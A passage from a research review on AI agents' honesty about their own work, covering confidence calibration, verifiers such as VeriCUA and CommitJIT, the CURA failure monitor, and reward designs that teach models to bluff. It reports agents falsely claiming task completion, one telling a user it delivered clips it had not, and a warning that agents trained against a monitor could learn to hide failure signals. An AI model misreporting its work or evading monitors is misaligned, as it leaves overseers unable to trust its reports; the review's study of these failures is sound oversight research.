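These models are about a year old. Their estimates were too high, and were also little use for telling good patches from bad ones. A good patch received a higher estimate than a bad one between 51% and 58% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs helped somewhat. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working. A reviewer told to find problems noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance; it failed. But for GPT-5.2 Codex, this instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad patches about equally. Kaddour and colleagues calibrated that model much better by rescaling its original estimates.

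Agents are also overconfident about their work in progress. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents on long tasks were 77% confident on average at the halfway point, though their success rate was 31%. By the end their confidence had fallen to 65%, which was still far too high. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) and *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) both found that stated confidence was too high but somewhat useful for ranking runs, so a developer could use it to decide which to check first.

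Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* and found that stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the number of steps the agent had taken. They also point out that good calibration on each step doesn't ensure good calibration on the whole task. Suppose an agent is right to be 95% sure of each of 20 steps. All 20 will succeed 36% of the time if the errors are independent, but 95% of the time if the errors all fall in the same 5% of runs.

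Training can improve calibration. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state at every step how likely it was to complete the task. Part of its reward was 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. The model maximizes this part of the reward, on average, by stating the true probability of success. If that probability is 0.7, the average reward is 0.79 for saying 0.7 and 0.70 for claiming certain success. In ALFWorld, a text-based environment, the average gap between confidence and success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, with no loss in task success.

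The model mainly learned which tasks it was likely to fail. It was worse at telling successful attempts from unsuccessful ones at the same task, which an agent needs to do when it reports on a particular address change.

A company could measure how reliable the agent's checks are instead of relying on the model's confidence. If staff compared several hundred "Saved" messages with the database, they would know roughly how often the message was wrong. They could then tell the agent to report an update only after reopening the record.

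### An agent that never reported failure

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) counted the completion claims of two agents on the same 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld. The stronger agent used the model Qwen3.7-plus as a gate that rejected impossible tasks, a planner, and an executor that operated the computer. The weaker agent was UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
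| Tasks solved | 290 | 113 |
| Completion claims | 331 | 214 |
| False completion claims | 64 | 118 |
| Share of claims that were true | 80.7% | 44.9% |
| Declared failures | 0 | 142 |

The stronger agent's claims were much more reliable, but by the decision rule they were worth having only if a false claim did less than about 4.2 times as much harm as a correct one did good. The agent failed 71 tasks but claimed success on 64 of them, mentioning no problem in 61. It was sometimes more candid in its reasoning. In one failed run, it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" before declaring the task done. Its claims were right 88% of the time in runs of up to ten steps, but only 41% in runs of more than fifty.

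Kumar and colleagues conclude that greater capability made the agent unwilling to report trouble. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the stronger agent had conflicting instructions. Under one passage, its executor had to declare failure as soon as it thought a task was impossible. Under another, it could do so only for unrecoverable errors and was not to question the gate. The gate wrongly let through seven impossible tasks, and the agent falsely claimed to have completed all of them. In four, the executor had correctly reasoned that the task was impossible but deferred to the gate.

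The weaker agent's 142 declared failures are also doubtful. It made no completion claim in 147 runs, and the same number reached the 100-step limit. In many of the declared failures, the agent may therefore have run out of steps without reporting failure.

### An alarm based on behaviour

Kumar and colleagues also built a monitor, called CURA, that looks for signs of failure without asking the agent. It gives each step a risk score based on six signals. These include how much text the agent is producing, how often its recent reasoning contains phrases such as "not working", and how little it is seeing that is new. The score rises when the signals depart from what is normal in successful runs. CURA then updates a running total:

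*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ − 0.5)

*S*ₜ is the score for the current step and *W*ₜ is the total. Every step subtracts 0.5 from the total, so the effect of one odd step soon disappears, but the effects of a series of odd steps add up. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a set level.

The researchers chose that level with successful runs they had not used to define normal behaviour. They started with a high level and lowered it in stages. At each stage, they ran a statistical test to check whether the alarm would sound in more than a chosen share of successful runs, such as 10%. They kept the lowest level reached before the test failed. This gives 95% confidence that the false alarm rate will stay within the chosen limit on similar tasks, but it doesn't guarantee how many failures the alarm will catch.

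With the limit at 10%, the alarm caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended, and sounded in 6.6% of successful runs. With the limit at 20%, it caught 61% of failures and sounded in 16% of successful runs. When the researchers repeatedly set aside some successful runs for testing, it caught 41% of failures at the 10% limit and 56% at the 20% limit. An alarm that only counted the agent's output caught 34% and 38% at the same limits.

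The absence of an alarm doesn't justify a claim of success. The published rates imply that, at the 10% limit, about 312 runs set off no alarm and 271 of those, or 87%, had succeeded. That is well below the 95% needed for the passport.

The failures it missed were mostly short and orderly. It caught 17 of 28 failures in tasks that involved several applications, but only 2 of 9 in the browser and none of the 5 in documents and the media player. An address change that the server dropped without an error would probably look orderly too, so the agent would still need to reopen the record to check.

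An early alarm leaves time to intervene. When Kumar and colleagues reran 70 failed tasks, the alarm sounded in 38, and each time Claude Opus 5 inspected the run and offered a correction or a new plan. Of the 70 tasks, 23 succeeded, the same number as when Claude Opus 5 planned all the tasks from the start. Some would presumably have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. The intervention may also have done some harm. Of 46 successful runs that had set off false alarms, 8 failed when rerun.

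Kumar and colleagues advise developers never to train an agent against such a monitor. The agent could learn to avoid the telltale phrases and keep failing.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Even a well-calibrated agent has a reason to guess if its graders give no credit for expressing doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* for tests that award one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, including SWE-bench, which tests code repairs. The tenth gives at most partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

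They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. At a threshold of 0.95 the deduction is 19, the same as *L* in the passport example. They want the threshold stated explicitly because the model otherwise has no way to determine how much risk the grader will accept. Letting the model search for answers doesn't remove the problem, since grading still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing.

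The argument applies only partly to agents that operate software. In a quiz, the grader marks the answer, but agent benchmarks often mark only the final state of the software and ignore the report. In a case from *EnvOpt* (2026), an agent attempted the same task twice. Both times, it tried to deliver audio clips before it had permission, and the tool refused. In one attempt, the agent apologised for the error. In the other, it told the user that it had delivered the clips. In both attempts, it later obtained permission, delivered the clips and received full reward.

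Such rewards give an agent no reason to drop a habit of claiming success. If a grader also reads the report and scores work higher when it sounds finished, the agent has a reason to overstate what it did. Smyth and colleagues cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, sometimes making them less honest.

### When training produces a bluff

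Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested how the size of a reward can teach a model to bluff. In one of their tasks, the model reads a short program and says whether it is correct. If it says the program is buggy, it must supply an input that makes the program fail, which a checker then verifies. Testing can't prove a program correct, so the model receives a fixed reward, *b*, whenever it says "correct".

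On a buggy program, answering "correct" is a bluff that always gets a reward of *b*. An honest attempt to expose the bug gets *r* if the input works, which happens with probability *p*. The average reward for trying is therefore *pr*, and the model should stay honest when *pr* is greater than *b*. For example, if a working input gets a reward of 1 and the model finds one 70% of the time, the average is 0.7, so a reward of 0.8 for "correct" would encourage bluffing.

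The prediction held up well in seven sets of experiments with small models. No run with *pr* above *b* ended with the model mostly bluffing. A few runs slightly below that point also stayed honest, because the model got better at finding working inputs before bluffing became a habit. In a related logic task, a simple classifier could still recover the right answer from the model's internal activity after honesty had collapsed, so the model still had the information it needed to answer honestly.

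Too large a reward for the honest verdict caused the opposite error. When *pr* was three times *b*, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

One set of experiments tested abstention by giving a model a guaranteed reward for saying "I don't know" to school mathematics problems. The model was initially about 70% accurate. When the guaranteed reward was too high compared with the expected reward for answering, the model ended up answering at most a fifth of the problems. A developer who wants agents to write "not verified" must likewise keep the reward for doing so below what an agent can expect from doing and checking the work, or the agent will stop trying.

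*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the size of the reward for abstaining controls the trade-off. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers considerably without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models. Neither this work nor Bottman and Oblomkov's trained an agent to admit that it had not checked its own actions. An agent can often check before it answers, so rewarding it for admitting ignorance might also teach it to skip those checks.

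### Tasks that cannot be done

Impossible tasks test a simpler kind of honesty, because any claim of success is false. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) turned ordinary tasks into 1,036 impossible ones. They ran each original task with three strong models, found the tools that every successful run had used, and removed those tools. People checked a sample of 283 altered tasks and confirmed that over 94% were impossible.

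Nine models then had to judge, before acting, whether they could do each task. GPT-5.5, the best of the nine, wrongly decided to continue in 23.5% of cases, and the worst did so in 73.9%. On the customer-service tasks, one model continued 99% of the time. Some models gave correct but unsupported answers without the tools they needed, perhaps because they had seen the test data in training.

Splitting the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average rate of wrongly continuing from 54.6% to 17.5%. A system that rejected more tasks of every kind would also lower this rate, so the drop alone doesn't show better judgement. The gate in Kumar and colleagues' agent is better evidence, because it rejected 20 of 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones.

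Other benchmarks test what agents do when they discover the problem during the task. *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026) includes phone tasks that conflict with what is on the screen. The agent should call the user and explain the conflict, and any claim of success counts as a critical failure. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) gives agents several alternatives to completing the task, such as messaging the user or reporting that the task is impossible. Even when the conflict was obvious, agents sometimes invented buttons that didn't exist, skipped steps they couldn't perform, or reported success early. Smyth and colleagues describe similar results from tests with broken tools and missing files.

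So giving an agent a way to admit failure is not enough. The impossible tasks in these tests are also easier in one respect than the address example, where the change may well have gone through. An agent that has learned to recognise impossible tasks could still report success too soon after clicking Save in an ordinary one.

### Two rates to read together

An agent could avoid every false claim by marking all its work "not verified". To expose this, an evaluation needs two rates with the same denominator:

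Silent error rate = tasks reported as verified that failed or broke a rule / all tasks

Verified completion rate = tasks reported as verified and correctly done / all tasks

An agent that always abstains scores zero on both rates. The rates also connect to the decision rule, because the average value of an agent's reports, before any deduction for checking, is the verified completion rate minus *L* times the silent error rate. The table applies this formula to the 1,000 invented saves and to Kumar and colleagues' two agents, treating every claim of success as a report that the task was verified.

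| When success is reported | Verified completion rate | Silent error rate | Average value if *L* = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every save | 80.0% | 20.0% | −3.00 |
| After the "Saved" message | 79.2% | 6.0% | −0.35 |
| After the message and a read-back that shows the new address | 78.4% | 0.06% | 0.77 |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Kumar and colleagues' stronger agent | 74.0% | 17.7% | −2.63 |
| Kumar and colleagues' weaker agent | 26.6% | 32.7% | −5.94 |

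The read-back removes nearly all the silent errors and lowers the verified completion rate by less than one percentage point. Random abstention does much worse. Compared with reporting success after every save, replacing a random half of the reports with "not verified" would halve the silent error rate to 10%, but it would also halve the verified completion rate to 40%.

A model's accuracy on the questions it chooses to answer can also mislead when read alone. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewarded a model equally for a correct answer and for admitting uncertainty. On one set of factual questions, the model's accuracy when it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, but it declined to answer 55.2% of the set. Correct answers fell slightly, to about 18% of all questions. Wrong answers fell from as much as 78% to about 27%, a large improvement that the accuracy figure doesn't show. The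 model still answered some questions, which is a little surprising because admitting uncertainty was always the safe choice.

Which of two agents is better can depend on the user, and a single ranking would hide this. Suppose one agent has a verified completion rate of 70% and a silent error rate of 2%, and the other has rates of 40% and 1%. The first is better for a user if a false claim does less than 30 times as much harm as a correct claim does good, and the second is better above that threshold.

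A low verified completion rate can also mean that the agent completed few of its tasks, so evaluators should also report how many it completed, regardless of what it claimed. If an agent completes 80% of its tasks but has a verified completion rate of only 40%, a person still has to check half of the tasks it completed.

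## Studies that measure observation and abstention together

Two verification systems from late 2026 look for more evidence about an agent's work and can abstain when they don't find enough. VeriCUA, which Sun and colleagues published in October, judges finished tasks on phones, computers and websites. (VeriCUA-4B, the small trained judge, is a separate system.) CommitJIT, which Abrich described in November, is a wrapper that checks the changes an agent makes to stored data as it works. The main results for both systems combine the effects of extra evidence and abstention, but some of the smaller comparisons come close to separating them.

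### How VeriCUA reaches a verdict

When VeriCUA has access to the device an agent used, it first checks which apps, folders and databases are there. It then turns the user's instruction into a list of requirements for the final state and marks each one hard or soft. Only hard requirements decide the verdict, and each has to follow from the instruction. If the task was to save a note, the note's text and the fact that it was saved are hard requirements. The folder where the app keeps notes is only a place to look, so a note in an unexpected folder should still pass.

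VeriCUA next chooses how to check the requirements it hasn't settled, for example by taking a screenshot, reading a file or querying a database. It can choose only from a fixed list of read-only commands, which is a stronger safeguard against changing the environment than the written instructions that VAGEN and VeriCUA-4B's Probe rely on.

Sun and colleagues call evidence "attested" if it shows the state of the task, and "asserted" if it shows only what the agent intended or claimed. Database entries and screenshots taken after an action are attested evidence. The agent's closing message and screenshots taken just before a click are asserted evidence, which can suggest where to look but can never establish that a requirement was met.

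VeriCUA marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. On a live device, one reading of lasting data, such as a file or a database, is enough to mark a requirement as met. Marking it unmet takes two separate checks that contradict it, since a single search may have been in the wrong place. VeriCUA returns success if every hard requirement is met, returns fail if any is unmet, and otherwise abstains.

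In one AndroidWorld task, a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two simpler verifiers passed the run, but VeriCUA read the phone's media database, counted the clips and rejected the run. In another task, the two simpler verifiers failed an agent that had correctly arranged a playback queue. VeriCUA found the queue in the app's database, in the order the user had requested.

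### Fewer false passes, but many abstentions

Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a single-pass judge, a model that is given the instruction and the final screenshot and must output either success or failure. Both used Gemini 3 Flash. The false-positive rate is the share of failed runs that a verifier marks as successful.

| | AndroidWorld (phone) | OSWorld (desktop) | ScienceBoard (scientific software) |
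|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, single-pass judge | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| False-positive rate, VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| Runs on which VeriCUA gave a verdict | 82% | 78% | 70% |
| Accuracy of those verdicts | 95.1% | 88.7% | 91.6% |

These false-positive rates count an abstention as a fail verdict. VeriCUA could therefore lower its rate by abstaining on failed runs, without recognising that they had failed. The following counts are approximate, calculated from the published percentages.

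| | Failed runs | Passed by the single-pass judge | Passed by VeriCUA | Rejected by VeriCUA | VeriCUA abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 41 | 6 | 3 | 29 | 9 |
| OSWorld | 201 | 56 | 28 | 136 | 37 |
| ScienceBoard | 129 | 32 | 7 | 85 | 37 |

(For AndroidWorld, these counts give slightly different rates from the published ones, such as 7.3% instead of 7.7%.)

On all three benchmarks, VeriCUA rejected fewer failed runs than the single-pass judge. On ScienceBoard, for example, it rejected 85 and the judge rejected 97. VeriCUA made fewer false passes because it abstained on many of the failed runs it didn't reject. It might have passed some of those if forced to choose.

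Still, VeriCUA abstained selectively and evidently had better information than the single-pass judge about which runs deserved a pass. Across the three benchmarks, each correctly passed 167 successful runs, but VeriCUA made 38 false passes and the judge made 94. If the judge had withheld verdicts at random until its false passes fell to 38, it would have kept only about 68 of its correct passes.

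About 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false passes on OSWorld were runs that the official scoring program had wrongly marked as failures. The single-pass judge's 56 false passes may include some of the same runs, so correcting the labels could lower both counts.

VeriCUA also had unusually good access on AndroidWorld, where it could read every file and database that the benchmark's scoring program could read. An agent that changes addresses through a company's website would rarely have that much access.

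### What stored data added

A smaller AndroidWorld test comes closer to isolating the value of evidence. Sun and colleagues ran VeriCUA once with only the phone's interface and once with commands that could also read stored data, and it could abstain in both runs.

| | Interface only | Interface and stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on which it gave a verdict | 45% | 82% |
| Successful runs it passed (recall) | 57.6% | 87.9% |
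| Failed runs it passed | 3 of 41 | 3 of 41 |

With stored data, VeriCUA passed ten more of the successful runs and rejected many more of the failed ones, but the number of failed runs it passed did not fall. The stored data mainly reduced abstentions rather than mistakes, because VeriCUA's rules already kept it from passing most runs that it couldn't confirm. A missing file or database entry therefore usually led to an abstention instead of a false pass.

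VeriCUA left 41 of the 74 runs undecided when it had only the interface and 13 when it could read stored data. If false passes are rare either way, the benefit of better observation is that someone has 28 fewer runs to check by hand. But 41 failed runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect on false passes.

Sun and colleagues also tested a verifier that could read stored data but could not abstain. For each task, a model wrote a program that inspected the phone and answered pass or fail. Together with the other results, this allows a rough comparison of verifiers by whether they could read stored data and whether they could abstain, using the same 33 successful and 41 failed runs.

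| | Had to answer pass or fail | Could abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Saw only the interface | Single-pass judge: 23 correct passes, 6 false | VeriCUA without stored data: 19 correct passes, 3 false |
| Could read stored data | Generated program: 28 correct passes, 8 false | Full VeriCUA: 29 correct passes, 3 false |

The verifiers that could abstain made fewer false passes, and those that could read stored data made more correct passes. This suggests that both abilities help, but the four verifiers also differ in other ways. The single-pass judge saw one screenshot, while VeriCUA could explore the interface. The model that wrote the generated programs had not looked inside the apps first, so a program could search the wrong place. The differences in results also amount to only a few runs.

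Repeating the same checks helped less than adding a new kind of check. On a harder set of AndroidWorld runs, VeriCUA gave a verdict on 78% of runs when it combined three passes that used the same tools. Adding a fourth pass that also had access to screenshots and image files raised this to 87%, while the number of runs wrongly marked as successful stayed at two. The visual pass also helped when the total number of passes was the same, so the extra attempt alone doesn't explain the gain.

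However, settling more runs on evidence doesn't always make the verdicts more accurate. For recorded runs on the website benchmark WebArena, VeriCUA always gives a final verdict, falling back on a quick initial judgement if the evidence doesn't settle the run. Giving it accessibility trees as well as screenshots raised the share of runs settled by evidence from 33% to 75%, but accuracy stayed at 80%. The evidence-based verdicts seem to have been no more accurate than the quick judgements they replaced. With the trees alone, evidence settled 85% of the runs, and accuracy fell to about 77%.

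### Checking only the actions that change something

VeriCUA checks the agent only after it has finished. CommitJIT intervenes earlier, but only when the agent is about to save, submit or send something. It does not check scrolling or opening pages.

Before a save, CommitJIT checks whether the names, dates and amounts come from the material the user supplied, whether a written policy forbids the action, and whether a log shows that the agent has already saved the record. After the save, it looks for confirmation on the screen. If necessary, it reopens the record, reads it from a separate session, or queries the database if it has access. When the saved values don't match, it gives the agent the differences and allows up to two repairs. If the repairs fail, it abstains and hands the task to a person.

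Abrich gives a mathematical argument against checking every step. Suppose a verifier wrongly objects to a harmless step with probability ε. A good run gets through one check with probability 1 − ε. If the errors are independent, it gets through *T* checks with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

With a 5% false-alarm rate, a verifier that checks each of 25 steps would wrongly stop 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72.3%, of good runs. If it checks only saves, the figure is 5% for a task with one save and about 14% for a task with three.

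This result depends heavily on the assumption that false alarms are independent across steps. An unfamiliar colour scheme, for example, may cause the verifier to wrongly reject nearly every step in one application and none in another. In the extreme case, all the false alarms would fall in the same 5% of runs, and checking every step would stop no more good runs than checking once. Real verifiers probably fall between independence and this extreme, though in one of Abrich's desktop tests, described below, a step-by-step judge stopped every good run.

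Abrich also argues that checking only the saves misses nothing, because an error in the stored data must enter through an action that changes that data. This holds if the wrapper recognises every such action, but some applications save as the user types. An agent can also fail by never clicking Save, which leaves no save to check. CommitJIT therefore needs another check at the end of the run, where it accepts completion only if it has found the required evidence.

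A direct comparison of the two approaches used eight runs of shop-administration tasks. Without a wrapper, all eight ended in silent errors. Checking every step reduced these to three and took 59 calls to the judging model, while checking only the saves reduced them to one and took 11 calls. But no agent completed a task under any of the three conditions, so the comparison could not measure false alarms on successful runs.

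### Evidence and strict abstention in hospital administration

HealthAdminBench consists of administrative tasks involving patient records, insurers' websites and faxes, often across several browser tabs. Abrich tested three versions of the wrapper on it. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| Version of the wrapper | Runs | Verified completions | Silent errors | Handed to a person |
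|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reloads one tab | 24 | 5 (21%) | 11 (46%) | 8, of which 5 had succeeded |
| Compares records across tabs | 24 | 11 (46%) | 10 (42%) | 3, of which 1 had succeeded |
| Compares records across tabs and abstains by default | 52 | 6 (11.5%) | 1 (1.9%) | 45, of which 17 had succeeded |

The first two versions could both abstain, but the second could look in more places. Verified completions more than doubled with the second version and silent errors hardly changed, much as in VeriCUA's test with stored data. The agents in the second batch also completed more tasks without the wrapper, 10 compared with 7 in the first, so the extra evidence explains only part of the gain.

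The third version shows the effect of strict abstention. Without a wrapper, the agents in these 52 runs had a silent error rate of 61.5% and a verified completion rate of 38.5%. The wrapper cut the silent error rate to 1.9%. The wrapped agents completed slightly more tasks (23 compared with 20), but their verified completion rate fell to 11.5% because most of the correct work went to a person for checking.

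The wrapper was not very good at choosing which runs to escalate to a person. Of the 45 it escalated, 28 (62%) had failed, only slightly more than the 56% failure rate across all 52 wrapped runs. Its passes were more informative, since six of the seven were correct. Seven wrapped runs picked at random would do that well only about one time in 40. The employee with the passport needs 19 correct reports for each false one, so six would not be enough, though a single error is too few to establish the true ratio.

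The starting figure of 61.5% may also be too high, because Abrich counts an unwrapped agent as claiming success on every run it finishes, regardless of its closing message. The agent may have honestly reported failure in some of the 32 runs counted as silent errors, and a user who read those messages would have been better informed than the comparison suggests.

### When verified completions survive

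The trade-off was much milder in some of Abrich's other tests. Each row compares the same tasks with and without the wrapper.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Verified completions | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm, earlier wrapper | 20 | 11 → 4 | 8 → 0 |
| OS-Harm, revised wrapper | 20 | 12 → 12 | 7 → 1 |
| ERPBench | 16 | 11 → 13 | 5 → 0 |
| HealthAdminBench, full set | 135 | 9 → 5 | 44 → 24 |
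| MedHarnessBench | 12 | 1 → 0 | 11 → 0 |

OS-Harm tests whether agents do damage while operating a computer. The earlier wrapper removed all the silent errors in its 20 tasks but left most of the completed work unverified. The revised wrapper cut the silent error rate from 35% to 5% and left the verified completion rate at 60%. To get that result, it had to tell good runs from bad ones about as well as the benchmark did, so abstaining more often would not have been enough. It also undid file changes in seven runs. Both versions ran on tasks from the same benchmark, so the revision may have benefited from what Abrich learned the first time, and fresh tasks would be a better test.

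The most encouraging result came from ERPBench, which uses business software. Silent errors disappeared and verified completions rose by two. In all 16 cases, the wrapper's verdict matched that of a program that graded the database. The wrapper may have produced the extra completions by catching wrong values in time for the agent to repair them. With so few tasks, though, a gain of two could easily be due to chance.

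In MedHarnessBench, by contrast, the wrapper abstained on all 12 clinical tasks, including the one that the agent had done correctly. The entire fall in silent errors, from 92% to zero, therefore came from abstention, and a program that always printed "not verified" would have achieved the same result.

In some tasks, the agent lacked a rule rather than a fact about the software. Appeals against insurers' decisions in HealthAdminBench, for example, depend on procedures that the agent may not know. In 20 of these tasks, a wrapper without guidelines still left 13 silent errors. Abrich then derived rules from ten demonstrations and tested them on 50 other appeals. Silent errors fell from 31 to 1, but verified completions also fell, from 19 to 10.

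When the wrapper could ask a simulated person short questions, about one for every three tasks, verified completions rose to 16, but silent errors also rose to 5. Asking for a missing fact can therefore recover some of the work lost to abstention, though the agent can still make errors in later steps. Real staff would also sometimes answer wrongly or late.

Abrich's company makes CommitJIT and sells services based on it. Many of the samples are also small. Silent errors on OS-Harm fell from seven to one, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but tests of 12, 16 or 20 tasks can't show how the wrapper would perform across a company's software.

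### One screenshot and two

Abrich also tested a visual judge without access to page text or stored data. The proposition about single screenshots implies that such a judge will struggle whenever the fact that decides its verdict is not on the screen.

The first test used 120 desktop runs by Claude Opus 4.5, of which 63 had succeeded and 57 had failed silently. A judge that looked at every step stopped all 63 successful runs. This fits the argument that false alarms accumulate, but a judge with a very high error rate at each step would stop them all even without accumulation.

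A small model that looked only at the points where the agent saved or finished did better on the good runs. At one setting, it stopped 11 of the 63 good runs and caught 15 of the 57 failures. It was barely better than guessing at ranking failures above successes from a single frame (AUROC 0.52). Some of this may reflect the small model's limits, since a stronger one might get more from whatever clues were on the screen.

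In the second test, Abrich trained a model to compare the first and last screenshots. The training runs came from six desktop applications, and the 160 test runs came from four others. AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.79, with the largest gain (0.50 to 0.91) in GIMP, an image editor where changes are usually visible. The model had also received new training, so the second screenshot may not account for the whole gain.

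After an adjustment for each application's normal appearance, the trained model stopped 6 of the 87 good runs and caught 38 of the 73 failures. A company that accepted every run the model didn't stop would accept 81 successes and 35 failures, so about 30% of the accepted runs would be failures. Abrich attributes most of the missed failures to files, mail folders and settings that did not appear in the screenshots. A second screenshot helps with visible changes, but catching those failures requires a source of information other than screenshots.

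An agent that abstains whenever the screen looks unfamiliar can stop when nothing is wrong. In 105 runs on a remote Windows desktop, CommitJIT never saved to the wrong record, but it stopped 40 runs unnecessarily. Some stopped because video compression had shifted the image by a pixel or two, and others because the text cursor was still blinking. A person would have to restart each of those runs.

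### The corrected crash experiment

Abrich's best evidence that observation can solve a problem without abstention comes from the retracted finding about duplicate records after a crash. Without the wrapper, GPT-5.6-sol created duplicates in 11 of 16 runs and the newer GPT-6.2-sol in 10 of 16. Neither model created any with the wrapper, which kept a log of saved records on disk.

Abrich concluded that the log solved the problem and that better models would not. However, the unwrapped agents could not read the page.

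In the rerun with page text, GPT-6.2-sol completed every batch and produced no duplicates in 32 runs without the wrapper. The wrapped agents did equally well but needed only 100 model calls, compared with 280 for the unwrapped ones, so Abrich now credits the wrapper only with saving work. Adding a prompt about retries to the unwrapped agents raised their calls to 462 and changed nothing else.

The page text may not be the only reason the rerun produced no duplicates, because Abrich changed six inputs at once. Zero duplicates in 32 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. The rerun covered only one type of fault. In nine of 48 earlier runs, unwrapped agents created duplicates, each time after the server saved a record but its reply was lost. Those agents also saw only the controls, and Abrich has not repeated that test.

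The correction also matters for other comparisons. If the ordinary agent lacks information that any real user would have, the measured benefit of adding a verifier includes the benefit of supplying that information. In a fair test, the agent has the same view of the software with and without the verifier.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies evidence and permission to abstain independently while holding everything else constant. The AndroidWorld grid covers all four combinations but uses different verifiers across them. Abrich's hospital tests use related versions of one wrapper but run them on different batches of work.

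In a preliminary run for *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 could check an assignment against a reliable source before answering. It checked in all 144 conversations, adopted none of the 96 false codes it was shown, and never abstained. This is desirable behavior for an agent that has a reliable way to check. But the run changed the available tool, the invitation to use it and the wording about abstention together, so its results don't isolate the effect of the tool.

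*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tests a verifier, Sauron, that checks evidence but cannot abstain. Sauron checks each claim against the original file or log entry before using it. In tests with planted faults, it caught 97% of them and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Competing verifiers did worse even with the agent's full log, so access to the evidence was not enough. Sauron can't answer "not verified". If it runs out of time, it marks the remaining requirements as unmet, and users can't tell these from requirements it checked and found unmet.

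The nearest design is in *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026), which examines a research assistant for a historical archive. One of its search tools returned the first 20 of 4,772 matching documents and printed "Found 20 document(s)". Agents that saw only such output often told users that they had found everything. Jeffries had other models verify 46 false answers that agents had written, and varied both the evidence and the question. Each cell of the table gives the share of 92 verdicts that accepted a false answer.

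| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Changing the question did nothing without the missing facts, and the facts helped only partly until the question gave the verifier a reason to use them. Jeffries would have missed this combined effect if he had varied only one of the two. Evidence and abstention could interact in a similar way, but this experiment did not vary whether the verifier could abstain. All 46 answers were also false, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored 0% too, and the table can't show how many true answers the best combination would have rejected.

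Jeffries also found that clearer evidence does not always lead an agent to admit what it doesn't know. When the tool stated its limits, with instructions on handling them, false claims about how much of a document it had searched fell from 100% of answers to 8%. In another set of questions, users asked for the number of a scanned page, but the tool had returned only a document number. Clearly labelling that number barely helped. Agents still made unsupported claims in 94% of their answers, and they correctly told the user that the output contained no scan number in only 7 of 120 answers.

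A cleaner experiment would give the same model one set of finished tasks, including successes and failures, in four conditions. The model would see only the final screen in two conditions and could also open the saved record in the other two. Within each pair, one condition would require the model to report success or failure, and the other would also let it report "not verified". The instructions would otherwise match, and the researchers would publish the verified completion rate and the silent error rate for every condition.

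The design should also have agents report on their own work, because VeriCUA judges other agents and CommitJIT can overrule the agent it surrounds. An agent that has just clicked Save might be less likely to write "not verified" than a separate verifier with the same evidence. The experiment would need to be larger than most of those above, because reliably detecting a fall in the silent error rate from 8% to 4% takes about 550 runs per condition by the usual calculation, or fewer if each condition uses the same runs.
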